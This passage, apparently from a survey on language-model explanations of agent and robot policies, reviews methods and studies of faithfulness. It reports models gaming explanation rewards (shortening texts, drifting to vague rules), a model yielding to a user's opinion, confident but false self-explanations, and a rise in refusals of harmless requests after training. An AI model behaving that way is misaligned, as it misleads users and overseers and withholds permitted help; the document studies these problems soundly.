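A tree path explains one move, whereas a person deciding whether to use a robot at all may want to know its general habits. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, produce a summary of the whole policy from a record of its behaviour, with no surrogate in between. The procedure has four steps:

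1. Run the agent for 50 episodes, each of which lasts until the agent finishes the task, fails or runs out of time.
2. At every step, convert what the agent observes and what it does into short descriptions, and store them with the reward so far. Hand-written rules do the conversion.
3. Put all the descriptions into a prompt that describes the task and asks for patterns in the agent's behaviour, and send it to GPT-4 Turbo.
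4. Generate ten summaries and keep one of them.

The software chooses one of ten summaries by representing the meaning of each as a list of numbers, averaging the lists, and taking the summary that is fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues say that summaries nearest the average tend to be too general, while those furthest from it dwell on particular episodes.

The experiments covered seven agents in small grid worlds, six trained by reinforcement learning and one that acted at random. In one world, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door. The summary of an agent that could see only nearby squares described it as following the wall on its right, and the summary of the random agent described its behaviour as unstructured. Some claims can be checked against the agents' statistics. The summary of the most efficient agent gave its usual episode length as 15 to 25 steps, and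 the true average was 20. The same summary described its rewards as near-maximal, which seems less accurate because the average was 0.73 and the maximum is close to 1.

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent assigned to them and wrote their own summaries. The researchers broke these into points and gave each agent's generated summary 1 for every point it contained, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss. On average, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, from 69% for the most efficient agent to 91% for one that crossed a room full of walls. The students then judged whether they agreed with the points that appeared only in the generated summaries. Across both stages, they supported 82% of the generated points.

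This is good agreement, but only about how the agents looked from outside. The experts saw far less behaviour than GPT-4 Turbo had in its prompt, so a statement they rejected might be true. It is also easier to agree with a ready-made statement than to come up with it. All the experts rejected the statement that an agent frequently "checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The record contains only observations and moves, so it could not show an agent checking anything.

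Admoni and colleagues also compared their text summaries with video summaries from HIGHLIGHTS, an established method that picks out important moments. Of the 192 online participants in the analysis, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, and the text scored higher on every rating scale. In a more demanding task, participants read or watched a summary and picked the matching agent from three short videos. Readers and viewers did not differ significantly in accuracy on any of the three questions, although readers were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent.

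One participant preferred text because the summary had helped them identify "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The agent was a neural network and had no such line of code. GPT-4 Turbo had described a pattern in the agent's movements, and the participant mistook this pattern for the agent's program.

### Experiments on the agent

Zhang and colleagues let users of their 2023 system ask what an agent would have done in a different situation, such as if a room had contained something else. The language model replied using the tree path already in its prompt, which covers only the original state. A changed state may lead down a different path, so the reply is a guess unless somebody runs the tree or the agent again on the changed state.

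Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, did run the agent again. Their system, LangXRL, finds the objects in the agent's camera image, blanks out one of them and feeds the altered image to the policy. The influence of object i is the difference between the agent's action probabilities with and without it:

influence of i = D_JS [ π(· | original history) ‖ π(· | history with i hidden) ]

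Here π stands for the policy's action probabilities, and D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap. Suppose the rescue robot gives east a probability of 90%, and hiding a warm patch in the image lowers this to 30%. The patch's influence is then about 0.3. If hiding a chair lowers the probability only to 88%, the chair's influence is less than 0.001.

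LangXRL repeats the test over time and links the objects in a graph to trace indirect influence, such as one car making another brake. It then looks for the object that most influenced the decision and the object that the decision most influenced. A template turns these into a sentence such as "I observed a pedestrian is moving rightward, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." LangXRL contains no language model, but later systems make this kind of experiment available to one. The experiment supports the claim that the agent brakes because of the pedestrian, since the decision changes when the pedestrian is removed. It gives weaker support to the claim that the agent brakes in order to avoid the pedestrian, because an effect on the pedestrian need not have been the agent's aim. An image with a blank patch may also be unlike anything the agent saw in training, in which case the agent's reaction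 reveals little about how it normally drives.

Seven developers and seven end users tried LangXRL on simulated driving and on the strategy game StarCraft II, and compared it with an explainer trained on human-written reasons. In the driving task, the researchers secretly replaced ten of the agent's decisions. Developers detected 87% of the changes with LangXRL and 66% with the other explainer. All the participants then drove a car themselves among the agents. They reached their destination without a collision in 90% of episodes after using LangXRL, compared with 68% after using the other explainer. With 14 participants, these figures are rough. LangXRL also let participants edit the agent's observations and watch its behaviour change, so LangXRL's explanations may not account for the whole difference. In fact, participants rated the other explainer's output slightly easier to understand.

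LangXRL runs the same kind of experiment whatever the user wants to know, whereas *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's question. It divides the work among five instances of a language model, each with its own instructions. A coordinator matches the question to an explanation tool, and an explainer puts the tool's output into words. When a question requires new software, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks it against the request, and a debugger helps to fix it.

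The trained agent in their test controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and has to keep two of the tanks at set levels. One tool estimates how much each water level contributed to the agent's action. Another splits the expected reward by source and by time. It simulates the finished agent and adds up the rewards, so the parts all describe the same future behaviour and the agent needs no retraining. Three more tools deal with counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened under different circumstances:

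- "What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?" The software fixes that action for a chosen period and simulates the result.
- "Why don't we get a more conservative behaviour?" The software makes the agent's actions change more slowly.
- "Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?" The coder writes a new controller, and the software runs it in place of the agent.

For a request such as "more conservative", the coordinator turns the adjective into a number, α, and the software changes each action by this rule:

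new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

If the last voltage was 4, the agent now chooses 6, and α is 0.3, the new voltage is 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.6. An α above 1 makes the controller overshoot, which counts as aggressive. Treating smaller voltage changes as "conservative" is sensible for a pump. But an engineer who meant "keep the tanks further from overflowing" would get an accurate answer to a different question, and the text would not show this unless the explainer stated how it interpreted the word.

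Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions, and the coordinator chose the intended tool for 97.5% of them when it ran on GPT-4.1 with a few examples in its prompt. With the smallest model they tried, the figure was 89%. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which two of the tools could have handled. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and tested no users. In one case, the user asked about the opposite control behaviour. In simulation, that behaviour stopped the water in one tank from first moving the wrong way but made the same problem worse in another tank. The explainer correctly attributed this to the connections between the tanks.

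In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) built a similar interface for planning software, which searches for a schedule and does not use reinforcement learning. Their language models translate a question such as "How can I find time to cook dinner?" into formal logic, then translate the planner's solution back into everyday language ("You'd need to cancel the sports match"). In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range, so the researchers added a component that suggests questions.

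*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that lets the language model choose which experiments to run. It covers traffic scenes with up to five vehicles. The language model receives a description of the scene and the user's question. It can then command a driving simulator to remove a vehicle, add one, change how one behaves from a given moment onward, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The simulator plays out the change and returns the result as text, and the language model drafts an explanation. The language model repeats this for up to ten rounds and then writes a final version.

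In one scene, the user asked why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. A language model ran the scene with vehicle 0 staying in its lane, and vehicle 0 had to slow down because vehicle 1 was merging in front of it. In a second run, vehicle 1 did not merge, and vehicle 0 continued smoothly in its lane. These two runs are good evidence that the merging vehicle mattered. Another model ran similar tests and wrote that vehicle 0 had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. Its tests showed that vehicle 0 would have stayed in its lane without vehicle 1, but they could not rule out that another condition, such as an approaching junction, was also necessary.

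Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations against an expert's account on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the simulations to the scene description raised correctness scores for all five models, in the best case from 3.59 to 4.23. Claude 3.5 also used the explanations to guess a vehicle's goal and next action. With the simulations, its guesses about the goal were more accurate for four of the five models. Its guesses about the next action were more accurate for two models and slightly less accurate for three, though the uncertainty on each figure is large.

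The comparison gave AXIS one advantage. For each question, the researchers reported the round whose explanation Claude 3.5 had scored highest, while the version without simulations had only one attempt. Someone using the system would not know which round was best. Quality also varied between rounds. In its seventh round, one model tended to remove a vehicle it had not tested before and then base its explanation on that result alone, leaving out its earlier findings. No people read the explanations, and the vehicles followed planning algorithms, not policies trained by reward. Gyevnár and colleagues expect the method to work for any trained policy that can run in a simulator.

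### Features inside the network

Every method so far uses only the policy's inputs and outputs. When a robot arm closes its gripper just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot had the bowl's position wrong or mistimed the grip. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) look for the answer inside the policy's network with a method called MIND.

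MIND works with vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Engineers often train these policies to imitate recorded demonstrations rather than to maximize reward, so there may be no action values to put into a template. MIND instead uses the network's internal activity, which exists regardless of how the policy was trained.

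At each moment, a layer of the network produces lists of thousands of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

activity ≈ constant + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Each u is a pattern, called a feature, and each α is its strength. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero at any moment. A feature that is on only at certain moments is easier to interpret than a number that is always on.

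Ahmed and colleagues listed concepts in advance, some describing the situation ("bowl grasped") and others what the robot is about to do ("gripper closing next"). Software names a feature after a concept if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is on, and the feature is on often enough when the concept is true. The name counts only if it passes the same test on new attempts at the task. This guards against features that respond only to particular recordings, which made up the majority in an earlier study of such policies.

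A name that passes shows that the feature and the concept occur together. To test whether a feature affects the policy's actions, the researchers clamp it, holding its strength at a high value while a simulated robot runs. In the OpenVLA policy, they clamped 14 features named after movements. For 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or random patterns had little effect.

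In another policy, π₀.₅, clamping a feature moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping the feature for movement along +x reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the way π₀.₅ encodes its decisions and regard the feature's name as correct. An explanation could therefore truthfully say that the feature for moving right was on, but a reader could not conclude from this that the robot moved right.

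The monitor learns how the named features normally behave in successful attempts. For each feature, it tracks whether the feature is on, how much it has been on over three periods, and how often it switches. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results to get an alarm score, and raises an alarm when the score stays too high. Because the score is a sum, the software can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed. Suppose "gripper near the bowl" has usually been on for 60% of the recent frames in successful attempts, but has not been on at all in this one, and its weight is −3. The feature then adds −3 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.8 to the alarm score.

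A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turns this record into a short note. It receives the instruction, the times when each named concept was on, what a successful attempt would show by then, and the concepts that contributed most to the alarm. It gets no video, and its prompt forbids mentioning any concept outside the list. If the feature for a grasped bowl never came on, the model must write that the policy did not represent the bowl as grasped, rather than that the bowl was not grasped. In the gripper example, if the closing decision comes on while "gripper near the bowl" stays off, this suggests that the gripper closed too early.

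The method detects failures well in simulation. On π₀.₅ it caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. In the OpenVLA tests, the notes also matched the record on 85 to 89% of questions about events such as grasping and placing. They were much less accurate about the type of failure, naming it correctly for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and a third of π₀.₅ failures, about as often as a fixed rule that read the same record. On a physical robot that put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, they were right for 3 of 8 failures. The main mistake was reporting that the robot had failed to place the lid when it had never grasped it, because features for holding the lid came on briefly while the robot was holding nothing.

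Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which doesn't distinguish all the stages at which a task can fail. Better writing would not help, because the note can't be more specific than the record. They had not yet tried clamping on the physical robot, and they don't report testing whether operators understand the notes.

### Access, coverage and typical errors

The four kinds of material place different demands on whoever wants an explanation, and they go wrong in different ways.

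| Material for the explanation | Access needed | Agents covered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate (Zhang and colleagues) | An agent to run, with inputs in the form of separate facts and not images | Hand-written programs in the tests, in principle any policy with such inputs | The tree picks the agent's move for a different reason |
| Record (Admoni and colleagues) | Logs, and software that describes them in words | Six agents trained by reward and one random agent, all in small grids | A pattern in behaviour passes for a rule or a motive |
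| Experiments (Wu, Kim and Gyevnár, each with colleagues) | The policy and usually a simulator; Kim and colleagues also need the reward code | Trained agents for driving, a game and water tanks, and driving planners | The system answers a different question, or the text claims more than the experiments support |
| Internal features (Ahmed and colleagues) | The network's internal activity and labelled attempts | Robot-arm policies, often trained by imitation | The list lacks the right concept, or a feature's effect differs from its name |

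The choice of method will often depend on what information and tools are available. An accident investigator may have only the logs, which are enough to describe the robot's habits but not to test its reasons. The manufacturer has the network and probably a simulator, so it could use any of the four methods and check one against another. If a tree path suggests that the robot turned east to reach an unexplored room, the manufacturer can mark that room as explored in a simulation and see whether the robot still turns east.

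The material a language model needs also depends on the user's question. Only an experiment can properly settle what the robot would have done if the corridor had been blocked, and a user who wants to know how the robot generally behaves needs many episodes rather than one tree path. None of the material fully replaces the language model's own assumptions about how robots behave, which caused GPT-4's mistakes in the "search" cases. Researchers can separately test a language model's knowledge of an environment with exact questions before using it to explain decisions there.

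Studies with readers have had mixed results. Tree-based explanations improved people's predictions most clearly, but they described hand-written programs. For agents that had learned from reward, Admoni and colleagues found that people preferred the text but were no better at identifying the agent with it. Wu and colleagues found gains among 14 people, who used an interactive system rather than only reading its sentences.

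## Training a model to write explanations

Training could replace a language model's general assumptions about robots with knowledge of a particular agent. But a model usually learns to write from examples, and nobody has a collection of true explanations for a neural network's decisions. Early researchers instead used people's explanations of their own moves in a game. More recently, researchers have trained language models with rewards, scoring each explanation by how well it helps a reader make predictions or decisions.

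### Reasons borrowed from human players

Frogger is an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played it. The players matched their transcribed remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules that produces a suitable remark for any situation, so that they could check a model's sentences against correct answers. They then trained a translation network to produce a sentence from the game before a move, the move itself and the game afterwards.

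On three maps, the network's sentences matched the right rule 69 to 80% of the time, compared with 17 to 20% for always using the most common rule. The network had therefore learned what a person would say in each situation. These figures don't show why an agent moved, because the grammar wasn't based on any agent's reasons.

The researchers also showed 53 people three robots fetching food in a disguised version of the game. The robots behaved identically, but one gave human-style reasons, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons. One wrote that the robot's remarks let them get into its mind, and another wrote that it felt like a friend.

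Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues built a version of Frogger for a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). The game paused for ten seconds after each move and turned on the microphone so the player could explain the move. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text immediately or after the game. The 60 players produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations, enough to train a network on people's own words without a grammar.

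The network writes rationales, the researchers' term for texts that justify an action as a person might. They trained two versions. The *focused-view* network received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and wrote short reasons such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The *complete-view* network received the whole board, but the researchers randomly blanked about a fifth of the squares to discourage it from learning coincidences. It wrote longer texts about what might happen next, such as which logs would arrive too late.

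In one study, 128 people watched five moves and rated three rationales for each: a generated one, a random remark from the players, and the human remark that the researchers had judged best. The generated rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four scales, which included human-likeness and how well the text justified the move, but lower than the best human ones. In another study, 65 people compared rationales from the two networks. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the agent when it gave complete-view rationales, and 15 when it gave focused-view ones. Participants also preferred the complete-view style for a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

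Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that these rationales do not necessarily reveal how the agent made its decision. They argue that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, yet others still find the reasons they give useful. They also argue that the method is fast enough for working alongside a robot. They recommend adding more technical explanations where accuracy matters.

The method has severe limits. Human players made the moves in the rating studies, so participants never judged an explanation of a trained agent's decision. The researchers also found that an agent trained by Q-learning could play Frogger well while seeing only a small window around the frog. Complete-view rationales gave most people more confidence, but they could mention a distant log that such an agent had no information about.

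### Rewarding explanations that reveal the action

With a reward, researchers no longer need examples of perfect explanations, because they only have to score what the explainer writes. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, score an explanation by how well a reader can work out from it what the agent did. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The explainer, a language model, receives the situation and the events that led up to it, but not the agent's action. It writes an analysis of the agent's reasoning.
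2. Three other language models read the situation and the explanation and give a probability to each possible action.
3. The reward depends on the probability they give to the action the agent really took.
4. Reinforcement learning shifts the explainer towards texts that earn higher rewards.

The explainer also receives a reward for each sentence, equal to how much the sentence changes the probability the guessers give to the true action. Suppose the rescue robot went east, and the guessers give east a probability of 30% before reading any explanation. The sentence "The heat reading is stronger to the east" raises this to 60%, so its reward is 0.3. If a second sentence about the battery lowers the probability to 55%, its reward is −0.05.

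Hiding the action prevents the explainer from copying it from the prompt, but the explainer must then predict the action, as a surrogate model would, and write a justification for it. When the prediction is wrong, the explanation justifies something the agent did not do. Like the Frogger network, the explainer also starts by learning from reasons that did not come from the agent. Before the reward training, Yang and colleagues trained it on explanations by another language model, o1-mini, which was given each action but had no access to the agent's reasons for it.

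The method was tested on battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents trained by reinforcement learning control individual units. A separate model, GPT-4o, predicted the agent's action from each explanation.

| Explainer | Share of actions GPT-4o guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.764 |
| Best rival trained with rewards | 0.722 |
| Rewards taken directly from the guessers | 0.640 |
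| Supervised training on the example explanations | 0.582 |
| o3-mini, with no further training | 0.455 |

Yang and colleagues also recruited 45 people with backgrounds such as engineering, chemistry and economics to read explanations and predict the model's decision. Their accuracy was 89% with the full method and 64% with the better of two competing methods. But the reported results are for mathematical word problems, not StarCraft. A clear worked solution helps a person solve such a problem regardless of how the model reached its answer. In a StarCraft battle, an agent may choose a move that people could not predict from general knowledge, so the results are weak evidence that people could follow explanations of the game.

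### Correcting the guesses

Language models are a cheap substitute for human readers, but their guesses can be wrong. In one legal question, a customer had slipped on an egg roll that had been on a restaurant floor for a long time. The explanation correctly stressed this, but a model that read it still gave a wrong answer a probability of 93%, so a reward based on that guess would have penalised a good explanation.

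Yang and colleagues therefore put another network, called a flow model, between the guessers and the reward. It starts from random numbers, z₀, and moves them step by step towards a set of scores, one for each possible action. In training, it learns to move in a straight line from z₀ to a guesser's scores, z₁, by minimising

average of ‖(z₁ − z₀) − φ(t, z_t)‖², where z_t = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀

Here φ is the direction the network proposes, and t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The network also takes the situation and the explanation as input. Different starting numbers lead to different scores, much as different people would judge the same text differently, and the reward uses their average. The flow model trains only on explanations from which a guesser picked the true action. In the egg roll case, which was not part of its training, the flow model gave the right answer the highest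 score.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that the guessers' scores are human judgements plus random noise of size σᵣ, and that the flow's starting numbers are noise of size σ. With |A| possible actions, the distance from the true human judgements is then

- with the flow model: at most ε + L√|A| · |σ − σᵣ|
- without it: at most ε′ + √|A| · σᵣ

where ε and ε′ are errors in fitting the guessers' scores, and L is a factor usually near 1. If σ equals σᵣ, the noise term disappears from the first line.

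This guarantee appears to contradict the paper's own definitions. If σ equals σᵣ and the flow model fits the guessers perfectly, it reproduces their scores, including the noise. By the first line, the remaining error is then zero, but the paper also states that the guessers' scores are √|A| · σᵣ away from human judgements. Both can be true only if there is no noise. The assumption that the noise is random is also doubtful, since language models may differ from people in systematic ways.

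The flow model still helps in the experiments, whatever the reason. In StarCraft, the score was 0.640 with rewards taken directly from the guessers and 0.764 with the flow model. The flow model's score fell to 0.662 without the component that picks out relevant words in the situation and explanation, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from picking out these words rather than from removing noise.

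### When an explanation gives the answer away

An explainer isn't given the agent's action in its prompt, but it could still earn a high reward by guessing the action and ending every text with "so the robot goes east." Yang and colleagues checked for this by masking every explicit mention of the decision before GPT-4o read the text. Most of the score did not depend on naming the action. The StarCraft score dropped only from 0.764 to 0.743, and the largest drop, on the mathematical problems, was from 0.804 to 0.768. The method also still scored higher than the two strongest competing methods when their texts were masked in the same way.

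Masking can't remove hints, though, and it is hard to say when a hint becomes a giveaway. "The only survivor is to the east" strongly suggests the robot's move without naming it, and it is also a perfectly good reason. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) accepts that an explanation may reveal the answer and still be good, and measures the two kinds separately. An explanation counts as leaking if a simulator, the model that stands in for a reader, can guess the decision from the explanation alone. The method then works out how much each explanation helps compared with seeing only the input, and gives both groups equal weight:

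LAS = ½ (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the robot's move and raise accuracy by 40 percentage points, while the other ten have no effect. The ordinary average gain is 36 points, but the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 20. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that very frequent leakage can still overwhelm this correction. Here, half the adjusted score depends on ten explanations, so one lucky guess would raise it by 5 points.

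Subtracting the simulator's accuracy without an explanation also matters for training. A simulator may work out the action from the situation and its own knowledge, as Poché and colleagues found when they used language models in place of human readers. The explainer then gets much the same reward whatever it writes, so training does little to improve its explanations.

### Rewards for naming what changed the answer

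Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its own decision by changing the input and observing whether the decision changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a reward. One of its examples is a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switches to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is added before "stayed late". Because adding that word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.

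Let I be 1 if the inserted word changed the decision and 0 if it did not, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it does not. The reward is

r = 1 if M = I, otherwise 0

The model loses the reward if it leaves out an influential word or mentions an irrelevant one. The inserted word was influential in exactly half of the training cases, so a model that always mentioned it would get an average reward of only 0.5.

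Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and measured the correlation between influence (I) and mention (M). A correlation of 0 means mentions are unrelated to influence, and 1 means they match perfectly. For random inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. These results are safer to rely on than those for inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer, because the paper reports identical opinion scores for reward training and supervised training. Supervised training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision, but they still did not mention such words in their explanations.

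The researchers looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they did not mention the inserted word. Shorter explanations lower the risk of a wrong mention but may leave a reader with less context. The models did not copy more of the question to be sure of including the right word. Training on one type of insertion transferred only weakly to another. Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 on opinions after training on random words, and Qwen showed no such effect.

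Another flaw is that the researchers identified the influential words only once, before training, and kept those labels as the model changed. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may therefore come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. The reward is also narrow, because an explanation that correctly mentions "secretly" earns full marks even if everything else in it is invented.

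Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built their training examples from similar tests and used no reward. For each word w in a text x, they hid the word and measured how far the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell:

influence of w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w hidden)

They then trained the model to name the word with the most influence. They tested the smaller of two models on short messages it had labelled positive or negative. Hiding the word it named changed its label 12% of the time before training and 30% afterwards. Hiding the word named in the constructed examples changed the label only 34% of the time. Often the answer depends on a combination of words, which a one-word explanation can't express.

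### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A reward can also apply to the whole text instead of one word. Hase and Potts (2026) use such a reward for reasoning traces in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Rewards for correct answers also shape these traces. They add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." A simulator reads the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how the model would answer without the cue. Reasoning that leads to a correct prediction counts as faithful. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the rewritten text becomes a training example.

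In one case, a model judged whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut after the user had suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model did not give the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it first argued that the act was wrong and then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still gave way to the user, but a reader could now see that it had. On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

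The gains were much smaller for more varied changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. Accuracy on these rose by about 2 percentage points, and on two of the four question sets it rose because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Training on cues did not help with these changes either, and even cues that argued against an answer remained difficult. The model seems to have learned to report a particular type of influence, which is not yet a general ability to explain itself.

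### Stated rules that match behaviour

An explanation can also be a general rule about a model's behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model how it handles a class of requests, then gives it one such request in a separate conversation. A function scores how well the stated rule fits the behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains the model to increase this score.

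In their simplest test, a model imitates 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, and must state that probability. The score is the log-likelihood of its flips under the probability it stated:

φ = h log p + (n − h) log(1 − p)

where h is the number of heads in n flips and p is the stated probability. If the model produces seven heads in ten flips, stating 0.7 scores −6.1, stating 0.5 scores −6.9 and stating 0.2 scores −11.9. The reward therefore favours the statement that best describes what the model does.

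At first, the model could imitate coins whose probabilities it had never been told, but it couldn't state those probabilities. After training, its statements were much closer to its behaviour. On ten coins left out of the reward training, R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that was given the true probabilities of the other coins did no better, scoring 0.62.

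The same mismatch can arise between a robot's stated rule and its moves, and there are two ways to remove it. If a robot claims to search the nearest room first but does not, its engineers can correct the claim or change the robot. Self-CTRL allows both, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

training loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Training leaves the model's behaviour unchanged only at λ = 0, where the model learns purely to describe itself. At λ = 1, the model learns to follow the rules it states, which is useful for control but means that the explanation prescribes the model's behaviour instead of describing it.

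Pres and colleagues compared these settings on requests that a language model might refuse. They had another model, Gemini, read each rule and write requests that the first model would refuse or accept if it followed the rule. Before training, the first model refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused under its rules. After explanation training, this rose to 92%, and the model still accepted 99% of those it should have accepted. Behaviour training cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless everyday requests rose from 1% to 10%.

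Rewarding agreement between words and behaviour has an obvious loophole. A model that claims to refuse everything and does so is perfectly consistent. The researchers also found that models tended to drift towards reporting a rule such as "be safe" for every situation, which fits almost any behaviour and predicts very little. They countered this in several ways:

- The prompt asks for what the model will not write, what it will write, and under what conditions.
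- Several language-model judges with conflicting moral outlooks score each rule, so a vague one tends to divide them.
- In behaviour training, a further reward penalises refusals that the stated rule does not require.

The training requests must also include some that meet the rule and some that don't. Qwen3-8B accepted so many requests that a vague rule and a precise one could score equally well. Similarly, if a robot's training runs never included a low battery, any claim about how it behaves with one would go untested.

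### Rewards based on human decisions

All these rewards use software or language models to judge the text. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an explainer on people's decisions. Their method, HD-RL, helps readers tell whether a short post was written by a person or by AI. The explanations list things to look for, without giving a verdict.

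The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, each of whom read posts accompanied by explanations from ordinary language models. They used these decisions to train a simulator, S, which estimates the probability that a person will choose each answer after reading post x and explanation e. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer y:

r = log S(y | x, e)

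The logarithm gives the most weight to explanations that mislead nearly everyone. Raising the chance of a correct decision from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12. The training also penalises long explanations and large departures from the original model's writing.

In a new experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,277 people to one of seven conditions. Participants judged 63.8% of posts correctly with HD-RL explanations, compared with 50.2% without any explanation. The next best method, at 55.2%, used the same procedure but with a language model making the training decisions instead of people. An explainer trained on 18,891 human preferences between explanations did no better than this second method, so rewarding explanations that people liked worked less well than rewarding explanations that helped them decide.

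The most important result for explaining other kinds of agent is the difference between people and the language model that stood in for them. With the same untrained explanations, the language model judged 76.4% of posts correctly and people only 51.3%, which is close to chance. Shu and colleagues suggest that the language model already knew how to recognise AI-written text. A score from GPT-4o, such as the one for StarCraft, may similarly overstate how much a person would learn. The difference is systematic, unlike the random noise that Yang and colleagues assume.

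The same method could be used with fire officers, who would accept or override a robot's proposed moves after reading explanations. Their decisions could then train a simulator. But the researchers would need to know which moves were right, and thousands of decisions are harder to get from fire officers than from volunteers on a website. The method also worked on a second task, besides spotting AI-written text. Participants identified a US politician's party from a speech 61.7% of the time with HD-RL explanations and 51.2% of the time with explanations from a model given good and bad examples.

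The results don't show that the explanations are faithful, because the reward depends only on whether the reader decides correctly. HD-RL's explanations may also suggest a verdict without stating one. For example, an explanation can describe the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" as an informal expression of feeling, which suggests a human writer, or as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests AI. For AI-written posts, 81% of HD-RL explanations pointed towards AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. Readers may have learned to recognise real signs of AI writing, or they may have followed the slant of the explanations. None of the seven groups saw the model's plain verdict, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations added to it.

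### Explanations that predict well but are false

An explanation that gives away the action is easier to detect than one that states a false rule. A reward like that of Yang and colleagues would give full marks to the false rule that the rescue robot heads for even-numbered rooms, as long as all the training took place in the robot's own hospital. Masking would not lower the score, because the rule doesn't mention an action.

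Rewards based on changed inputs are therefore better protected, but only against the changes that researchers include. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to cover a wider range of changes. Their system searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour by a language model, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two quantities from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The names had misled the model, although they had no effect on what the code did.

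The researchers used these experiments to train models in two ways. Some learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They improved substantially, even on conversations from a source absent from their training, and did about as well as a stronger model that read the same conversation. Others learned to write full explanations by training on those the system had produced. Their explanations helped weak simulators predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change that behaviour were often wrong.

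The training was supervised, so the study doesn't show what training with a reward would have produced. It does show that training can make explanations more specific and more confident without making them true. It also shows that the choice of simulator matters, because a reward from a weak simulator would have favoured texts that misled a better-informed reader. An experienced fire officer who already predicts the robot fairly well might be such a reader, although the study tested no people.

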